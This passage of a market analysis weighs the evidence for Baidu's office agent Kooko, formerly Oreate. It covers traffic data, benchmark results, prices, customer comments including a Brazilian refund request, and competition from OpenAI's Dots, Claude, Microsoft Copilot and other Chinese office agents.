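Hundreds of millions of web addresses exist, so the rank means Oreate's site was well used for a product that had been a general workspace for only four months. This makes Baidu's earlier figure of 1.2 million users more believable, but it can't confirm the later figure of 10 million, because Oreate gained most of those users after November and the rank is from January. The rank also doesn't show how many people visited the site, let alone how many were customers.

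Website traffic can overstate or understate how many people use the agent. URLert notes that Oreate hosts documents that people share through links, so an investor who opens a founder's presentation adds to the traffic without using the agent. People who work in the new desktop client or app, however, may rarely visit the site. Download estimates for the mobile app could eventually help check Baidu's figures, but only for the period since September.

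URLert also dates the registration of Oreate's web address to September 4, 2024, which fits the October 2024 release date Morris gave for version 1.0.

### A government centre's test of Wenku

In August 2026, China's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center ranked Baidu Wenku first in a comparison of five office agents. The centre belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. According to Deep News' *National Industrial Information Security Center Releases Office Agent Report*, Wenku, which it calls "Baidu Library", was the only product in the top tier. Wenku had also led the centre's test of AI slide makers the year before.

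The testers checked whether an agent could do a whole job in Word, PowerPoint and Excel. They used four kinds of work: reports for an employer, academic research, teaching, and study materials for the Chinese Communist Party. They also considered how the agents handled sensitive information.

Deep News reports that Wenku could collect material, organise data, draft a report and let the user edit it online. When Wenku made several files for one job, their figures, charts and conclusions were consistent. This is encouraging for Kooko because it shares a framework with the Chinese products.

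However, Deep News' article reads much like Baidu's advertising. It calls Wenku's slides "the gold standard for PPT aesthetics" and says Wenku scored far ahead of its competitors on features and ease of use, but gives no scores. It also doesn't name the other four products, or say how many tasks each attempted or who judged the results, so it is hard to tell whether Wenku beat China's strongest agents or weaker ones, or by how much.

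The test also covers things that matter less outside China, such as study materials for the Communist Party, which Kooko's customers in Brazil don't need. Wenku's document library, an advantage in China, would also help them less.

### A later test without Kuku AI or Kooko

SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that tests language models, published more detailed results for October 2026. It gave eight Chinese office agents 13 types of task in document processing, writing and data analysis. The testers considered how well each agent handled files, planned work across several documents, followed instructions, stayed within set limits and wrote.

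中金在线's *SuperCLUE办公AI测评* (2026) gives these overall scores:

| Product | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao Work | ByteDance | 85.33 |
| Kimi Work | Moonshot AI | 84.57 |
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | 83.99 |
| Baidu Buddy | Baidu | 82.68 |
| Qianwen Office | Alibaba | 78.38 |
| Raccoon | SenseTime | 69.20 |
| Spark Work | iFlytek | 69.12 |
| Nano Work | 360 | 53.13 |

Kuku AI, Wenku and Kooko were not among the eight. Baidu Buddy finished less than three points behind the winner and came second in document processing, with 82.93. But it is a separate agent with different tools and data, so its scores don't show how well Baidu's other products work.

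The results for each kind of work may be more useful to Kooko's customers than the ranking, because a product can be quite good at handling documents and still do badly at data analysis. All eight agents scored above 72 in document processing. In data analysis, which had the lowest average score (71.72), they ranged from 16 to 88.

That is a good reason to test Kooko on a spreadsheet before relying on it. The café owner could upload last year's takings, which an accountant has already totalled, and check whether Kooko gets the same totals, because a chart can look good even when its figures are wrong.

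Neither test is a good guide to jobs like the burger shop's order in Brazil, because both mostly cover ordinary office files rather than logos, videos and web pages. A test for Kooko's main market would include those jobs, give the instructions in Portuguese and Spanish, and check details such as prices and decimal commas.

Baidu could arrange one, since it already uses benchmarks to promote other products. In May it said DuMate had achieved the best results so far on several international tests of agents. When it launched Kooko in September, it cited no benchmark and offered only customer stories and the 72% figure as evidence of quality.

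### Prices

Baidu did not announce a price for Kooko in September. Future Tools listed Oreate as "Paid" in August but gave no amount. When the product launched on Product Hunt, one commenter asked whether Oreate would charge by subscription or per presentation, and whether there would be a free version, according to hunted.space.

By May 2026 Oreate was selling subscriptions in US dollars, judging by a customer's request for a refund. 聯合新聞網 reports that Alibaba charges 19 to 128 yuan a month (about $3 to $19) for Qianwen Office in China. Baidu could charge more than that abroad, where many people are used to paying for software, but it can't charge Brazilian freelancers very much, because a $20 subscription would take about a fifth of the income from the burger shop's order.

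Kooko's price also affects how to interpret Baidu's growth figure. If Kooko is cheap, a given amount of ARR represents many customers, and losing a few hundred hardly matters, but at a high price the same ARR could come from a few companies.

### What customers have said

Product Hunt's *Oreate Reviews* showed an average of five stars for Oreate by February 2026, but from only four reviews. One reviewer, a student named Ayan Dutta, liked the clean layouts and found the product easy for beginners. Dutta believed it could save hours, though the promise of work in "minutes not days" might need more testing.

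Many of the comments below the launch post are congratulations, some from people who don't seem to have tried the product yet. A few are more specific. Andrew Jameson tried the slides feature and thought the layouts looked very professional. According to a comment on Product Hunt, another user, Nika, got an outline with no content, and the PDF download failed. These could have been ordinary launch-day faults, and Baidu has since rebuilt the product.

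JaredL, another commenter, asked how Oreate made sure its citations were accurate, which he considered critical for academic work. If Kooko also has Kuku AI's data tracing, that would help with this.

The refund request is the most relevant to Baidu's plans for Latin America. A customer wrote in Portuguese on Product Hunt that they had subscribed on May 8, 2026, and regretted it the next day. They said the price was too high and that they hadn't noticed it was in dollars because the first screen showed only a "$" sign. They asked to cancel and get a refund, citing a seven-day limit for returning online purchases.

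The customer was probably in Brazil, where consumer law allows seven days to withdraw from an online purchase. Brazilians write prices in their currency, the real, as "R$", so a plain "$" is easy to misread. A dollar is worth about five reais, so someone who mistakes 20 dollars for 20 reais pays about five times what they expected. Baidu could prevent this by writing "US$", or preferably by charging in reais.

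Another Product Hunt commenter warns of "reports of billing issues, poor customer support" and advises people to check the facts in Oreate's work. The commenter doesn't say where those reports came from or describe a problem of their own, so this is weaker evidence than the refund request. The same comment appears in hunted.space's copy of the launch, so the two are a single complaint.

A handful of comments can't establish a failure rate, because people who congratulate a team on launch day are unlikely to complain about their bill, while people who want a refund have a strong reason to post wherever the company might see it. Larger collections of reviews, such as those in app stores, would be more informative, especially from people who had paid for several months. Until Baidu publishes its prices and refund terms more prominently, it is safer for new customers to check the currency and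 renewal date before entering a card number.

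## Can Kooko compete with ChatGPT, Microsoft and other Chinese office agents?

Kooko can probably compete for small jobs that need several matching files, especially from freelancers in Latin America. But its rivals now make most of the same things. ChatGPT's $20 plan includes an agent that can help build a website and a launch video, and Microsoft has put Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside its own assistant. Baidu also has much less material to draw on abroad than in China, where it has a huge stock of documents and customers' files.

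### OpenAI and Anthropic

Since September 2026, ChatGPT has included personal agents called Dots. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the conversation. At first, Dots were available only on certain business plans and the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan worldwide.

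The uses in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* overlap heavily with Baidu's customer stories. A Dot can help someone with a side business build a website and create a launch video, then keep looking for customers. At work, it can find a promising lead overnight, help tailor the pitch and update the slide deck. Baidu's published examples of Kooko end when the files are ready, so OpenAI also offers help with a later part of the job.

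Dots can use more than 10,000 plugins, including Google Drive, Gmail, Slack and Figma, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. The cheaper plan has limits. Any work a Dot hands to ChatGPT Work or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, counts towards the subscriber's usual allowance. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that OpenAI wouldn't disclose the daily caps, so it is hard to know how many websites or slide decks $20 buys.

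Anthropic has added office features to its assistant, Claude, one at a time. Claude began creating PowerPoint files in October 2025, according to Asplund's *RIP AI Slides 2022-2026*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra. Cowork, an agent that can build a deck from data and files on the user's computer, followed in January 2026. Anthropic then launched Claude Design, where users can set a visual style, edit the result directly and export it to Figma or Canva. Claude can also search a customer's Google Drive and Gmail, according to Anthropic's documentation.

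### Google and Microsoft

Many of Kooko's customers already write documents and make slides in Google's and Microsoft's programs. Google offers its Gemini models inside Docs, Sheets, Slides and Gmail, and sells companies a Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Claw Times, a small site about AI agents, sees this as part of a wider pattern of cloud companies adding agents to office products people already use. Someone who keeps a spreadsheet in Google Drive can ask Gemini about it without first connecting it to anything.

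Microsoft's Copilot assistant can now create and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files without the user opening those programs. The file appears beside the conversation, and the user can edit it by hand or ask Copilot to change it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint nella chat*. Copilot saves the file to OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, where colleagues can work on it at the same time.

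Copilot customers can choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, or let Copilot pick one for each request, according to *Copilot diventa il centro del lavoro* (2026). Kooko almost certainly can't offer Anthropic's models.

### Chinese agents sold abroad

Alibaba's Qwen Work is the Chinese product most like Kooko. It combines three earlier agents, QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong. Its international edition entered public testing in late August, less than a month before Baidu announced Kooko. Alibaba is focusing first on Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, according to dpa-AFX's *Alibaba Launches QwenWork International Edition For Global Workplace AI Market* (2026). Qwen Work makes documents, images, video and audio, and builds websites with hosting, a database and the customer's own web address. Users can also save a successful job as a skill.

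A restaurant could therefore use Qwen Work to publish a page and collect orders, which goes beyond the landing page in Baidu's Brazilian story. But the international edition supported only English and simplified Chinese at launch. Alibaba planned to add Spanish and Portuguese later, according to MGR Online's *อาลีบาบาส่ง QwenWork โกอินเตอร์ ชู AI Agent ทำงานแทนคน บุกตลาดโลก*. That gives Baidu some time in Brazil and Colombia, though translating an interface is one of the easier parts of entering a market.

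Tencent launched WorkBuddy globally on May 29. It can analyse data, write reports, run several agents in parallel and take instructions from messaging apps such as Slack, Discord and Telegram, according to Tencent Cloud's *Tencent Rolls Out New AI Tools and Enterprise Solutions for Global Markets* (2026). Tencent sells a separate product, Miora, for graphics and video, so a burger shop that wanted a logo and a pitch deck would need two Tencent products but only one from Baidu.

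Southeast Asia is one of Tencent's main targets. In October, Tencent (2026) announced that it was expanding WorkBuddy for international companies, with security controls and links to their business systems. These are different customers from the self-employed people Baidu serves in Latin America. The two companies are more likely to compete directly if Baidu starts selling Kooko to large firms, or if Tencent makes more use of the data centre it has run in São Paulo since 2021.

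ByteDance has been selling office software abroad for longer than its Chinese rivals. It launched Lark, a workplace app with chat, documents and calendars, in 2019, five months before the Chinese version, 李 reports. Lark gained only "modest traction", according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Launches Voice-Driven AI Workspace AnyGen*. ByteDance released AnyGen overseas in December 2025. It turns voice notes into reports, uploaded data into charts, and rough material into editable slides. It could suit a shop owner who would rather talk into a phone than type.

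ByteDance now seems to be putting more effort into its Chinese office agent, Doubao Work. It launched the agent in August and closely integrated it with Lark, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026). In December it opened Doubao Work's "AI coworkers", agents that a whole company can share, to enterprise customers, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026). ByteDance could offer these features abroad through Lark, an office app it already has there, though not a very popular one.

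### Price, files and finished work

| Product | Main market abroad | Files and services it can reach | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kooko | Latin America first | Local and cloud files the user authorises, though Baidu has not listed the services | Documents, slides, spreadsheets, websites, videos |
| ChatGPT with Dots | Worldwide | Google Drive, Gmail, Slack, Figma and thousands of other plugins | Slide decks, websites, videos, sales messages |
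| Claude | Worldwide | Google Drive, Gmail, files on the user's computer | PowerPoint decks, visual designs |
| Microsoft Copilot | Companies worldwide | OneDrive, email, meetings, Teams chats | Word, Excel and PowerPoint files |
| Qwen Work | Asia, the Middle East, Latin America | Local files, with more links to international tools planned | Documents, hosted websites, images, video, audio |
| WorkBuddy | International companies, with a focus on Southeast Asia | Messaging apps and company systems | Reports, data analysis |
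| AnyGen | Outside China | Voice notes, photos, links, uploaded data | Reports, charts, editable slides |

Prices are hard to compare without one for Kooko. Microsoft charges firms with fewer than 300 users $21 per person a month for Copilot, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 users get free Copilot Chat integration*, on top of a Microsoft 365 plan. That makes ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, the obvious benchmark for a freelancer. If Baidu charges about the same, Kooko has to do some jobs noticeably better. A lower price would make it easier to keep Kooko as a second subscription.

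How a company charges can matter as much as the monthly fee. Alibaba sells Qwen Work by subscription and credits, which customers use up as the agent works. A freelancer who has agreed to make a website for a fixed $97 can't predict how many changes the client will want, and with credits each change could reduce the profit. Microsoft's marketing chief, Jared Spataro, is trying to exploit this uncertainty by pointing out that Copilot users don't spend extra credits on making slides and spreadsheets. Baidu could also appeal to these customers with an unlimited plan, but heavy users might then cost it more than they pay.

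The table shows that little of the finished work Kooko can produce is unusual now. Asplund argues that slide-making has gone from being a separate product to a feature of chatbots, design tools and office suites. Tome, an early slide maker, reached 10 million users, about as many as Baidu claims for Kooko. It had raised $81 million but earned only $3.5 million in annual recurring revenue, or 35 cents per user, and moved into other business software. Its rival Gamma kept making slides and passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue in October 2025. Gamma has since expanded into websites, documents and social media material, which brings it closer to Kooko.

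### Is there room for another subscription?

Baidu says it isn't trying to beat ChatGPT directly. Lucia says the company expects the AI software market to keep growing and wants to make Kooko more useful in particular places and industries. Adam Wen's main evidence is that many of Kooko's paying customers also use ChatGPT or Claude.

This is plausible, because office work already involves several programs. A designer might plan a campaign with ChatGPT, make the material in Kooko and correct the final spreadsheet in Excel. Other companies' sales also suggest that people will pay for an agent from a company that owns neither a leading model nor a popular office suite. Genspark, for example, had reached $250 million in annualized revenue by March 2026.

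But Wen was speaking in September, when Dots was new and cost at least $100 a month. A customer who paid for ChatGPT to think through an idea and for Kooko to produce the files can now try both tasks with their existing $20 ChatGPT subscription. Wen's observation would be more convincing if Baidu showed that these customers were still paying for Kooko in January.

Wang Ying has been even more relaxed about competition, at least in public. At the launch of Kuku AI in August, she thanked the big technology companies for advertising AI office work and enlarging the market. When asked how Kuku AI differed from other products, she suggested asking the others how they differed from Kuku AI, 智东西 reports. She argued that Kuku AI's daily usage showed Wenku and Netdisk had chosen the right path. The argument is reasonable in China, but it depends on two services that few of Kooko's customers use.

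### Is Microsoft stuck with its editors?

Wang's most specific argument, which she made to reporters in September, is that Microsoft would struggle to turn its products into a general-purpose agent because it had built them on editors and then added AI. People open a file in an editor and work on it themselves, whereas they give an agent a goal and let it decide which files to make. Wang thinks Microsoft would find it hard to give up the old way of working and build something for AI from the start.

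Microsoft's spring releases fit her description. In April the company made Copilot's agent features generally available inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so users still had to open a program before asking for help. Customers don't seem to have minded much. Microsoft's own data showed satisfaction rising over the previous month by 65% in Excel, 21% in Word and 25% in PowerPoint, according to Technology Record's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities now generally available across Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint*. Microsoft did not give the starting levels, but the increases suggest that adding an agent to an old editor can work quite well.

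In September, the same month Wang made her argument, Microsoft presented a redesigned Copilot that puts Office inside the assistant. IT之家's *微软 Office 翻开新篇章* (2026) describes this as a reversal of Microsoft's AI strategy for office work. Microsoft made the new version generally available to Copilot customers on November 17 at its Ignite conference, where chief executive Satya Nadella said that "apps are just plugins to Copilot", according to ITPro's *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*. Users can now start with a request and let Copilot choose the tools, which is the change Wang expected Microsoft to find difficult.

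Wang's argument is also weakened by her own point that Baidu's long-established editors helped Kooko expand quickly. Editors should help Microsoft even more, because most offices use its file formats. A client can open a PowerPoint deck from Copilot in the program it was made for, while Baidu has to make sure that fonts and charts stay intact when a deck moves from Kooko's editor to PowerPoint.

Wang describes good product development as building a house while tearing it down and saving the useful parts for the next one. Microsoft appears to have done this with Office, whose editors it moved into a new product.

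Microsoft charges a fixed subscription for everyday use of Copilot but bills by usage for Cowork, which handles longer jobs, and for Code and Autopilot, according to Finance.ua's *Microsoft представила новую версию Copilot*. Autopilot is a persistent agent that can take over whole responsibilities, and Microsoft had not announced its final prices by November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint e lancia Autopilot*. A company with an IT department can work out which licence it needs, but a self-employed designer in Rio may not want to, so Baidu could win her over with one simple plan priced in reais.

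### Other companies hold the files

The strongest objection to Kooko's chances abroad is Lucia's point about data. Baidu's advantage at home depends on Wenku and Netdisk, but most people outside China keep their work with Google, Microsoft or other companies.

Those files matter because they contain private facts that an agent can't work out by reasoning. Suppose a freelancer asks for a new brochure for a café. The folder contains three price lists, and the café's owner approved the second one by email after rejecting the third. An agent that sees only the folder will probably use the newest list and print the wrong prices. An agent that can also search the email has a good chance of finding the right one. A better language model might design a nicer brochure, but without the email it would still have to guess the prices.

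Microsoft's Work IQ system draws on a company's emails, meetings, chats and documents, and on how its people work together. Nadella calls it "perhaps the most important data asset you have", ITPro reports. Baidu doesn't have this material for an office in Bogotá that uses Outlook and Teams, so even if its document templates were better than Microsoft's, it wouldn't know which proposal a customer rejected last week.

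Owning the storage also makes the agent easier to start using. With permission, Baidu can index a Netdisk customer's files before the customer asks for anything. With another company's storage, the customer has to connect the account, and the agent can reach only what that company's interface allows. Google or Microsoft could later change the terms or offer the same feature in its own product.

The disadvantage is probably smaller among the self-employed than in big offices. A freelancer who finds clients on Instagram may get the brief in a direct message and the photographs from the client's phone. Microsoft doesn't have that material either, so the freelancer must give it to whichever agent they use. That makes Baidu's choice of Latin American freelancers more sensible, though Kooko has no special access to their work.

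### Connectors, local data and memory

Baidu hopes to make up for this with connectors, local data and memory. Connectors are essential, but they mostly help Kooko catch up. ChatGPT and Claude already connect to Google Drive. QoderWork, one of the agents that Alibaba merged into Qwen Work, connects to Microsoft 365, Google Calendar, Notion and Slack, according to Qoder's documentation.

Building a connector has also become easier. Many services now support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets an AI model use outside programs and data without a different kind of connection for each. Tencent uses MCP to let WorkBuddy access a company's data where they are already stored, including in business software from SAP, Salesforce and the Brazilian company TOTVS, according to Exame's *Tencent lança Buddy One, aposta chinesa contra OpenAI e Anthropic em agentes*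 (2026). The customer writes a skill that describes how the data are organised. Baidu could do the same for small Brazilian businesses, but its rivals can use the open standard just as easily.

A connector is also useless if the customer's employer won't allow it. Harvard University, for example, reviews each connector for security and privacy before staff can use it with university data. *AI Connectors*, a list kept by Harvard's IT department (HUIT), lists Google Drive as allowed with some approved AI tools and OneDrive with fewer. To sell to large organisations in Europe or North America, Baidu would have to get both Kooko and its connectors through reviews like this. 李 thinks Microsoft and Google have largely closed those markets to competitors.

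Local data could set Kooko apart more than connectors do, especially if Baidu obtained material that isn't on the open web, such as tested proposals from Brazilian designers or contract templates checked by Colombian lawyers. Wenku took many years to collect its documents in China, and Baidu has not announced an equivalent library in Portuguese or Spanish. Without one, Kooko would mostly search the same public pages as its competitors, and Google already covers those pages very well.

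Memory is the part of Baidu's answer that improves most with time. After a freelancer has used Kooko for a year to make menus and posters, it could have a useful record of how they work and what each client likes. Switching to another agent would mean losing that record or explaining it all again. But rivals are building similar records. Dots draw on past conversations in ChatGPT, which some customers have used since 2022, and Qwen Work can optionally carry preferences from one session to the next.

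Customers also have to stay long enough for the memory to become useful. Asplund puts the median one-month retention rate for generative AI apps at 14%. If Kooko matched that rate, 860 of every 1,000 new users would leave within a month, before the agent had learned much about them. Paying customers usually stay longer than people trying a free product, and Kooko may do better than the median. Even so, it has to do the first few jobs well without any memory of the customer.

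Baidu could also compete by giving people more control over what the agent remembers. According to Engadget, OpenAI doesn't currently let users delete individual memories from a Dot, so they have to delete the whole Dot. If Kooko let users delete one project's memories and keep the rest, it would have an advantage with freelancers who have many clients and may have to erase one client's information when they stop working together.

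### Baidu's other agents

Kooko's team also has competition inside Baidu. In March 2026 the company launched several agents based on the open-source agent OpenClaw. They included DuMate for computers, RedClaw for phones and DuClaw for the cloud, according to Reuters' *Meet the lobsters* (2026). They could make presentations, edit videos and do research, all of which Wenku's agent could already do. Shen Dou, who leads Baidu's cloud business, presented them, while Kooko and Kuku AI belong to Wang's group.

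By May, Baidu was calling DuMate a "unified gateway" to its search service, its coding agent Miaoda and another agent called Famou. Baidu describes Kuku AI in much the same way, so two of its business groups are each building a product where people are supposed to start their work.

Baidu has focused DuMate on China, so the overlap abroad is mainly between Kooko and MeDo, the overseas version of Miaoda. The Colombian founder could design a prototype in Kooko and then build the working app in MeDo. If the two products don't share files and memory, the founder would have to explain the business again in MeDo, much as Oreate's users had to repeat themselves before the May rebuild.

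Some of Baidu's competitors have been merging their products. Alibaba combined three agents into Qwen Work. ByteDance decided in July to fold Lark into its Doubao and cloud businesses, according to *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October Tencent launched Buddy One in China, a package that connects WorkBuddy to Tencent's document, meeting and search tools through one account and one balance of credits. Customers have fewer product names to learn, and the companies don't have to build the same connector several times.

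Separate teams can try different approaches, though, and DuMate's ability to operate software on the screen could help Kooko abroad. With it, Kooko could open a customer's Google spreadsheet in the browser before Baidu builds a connector. This would be slower than using a connector, the agent might click on the wrong thing, and the customer would need to trust it with everything on the screen. But Kooko now has a desktop client, and another Baidu business group already has the technology.
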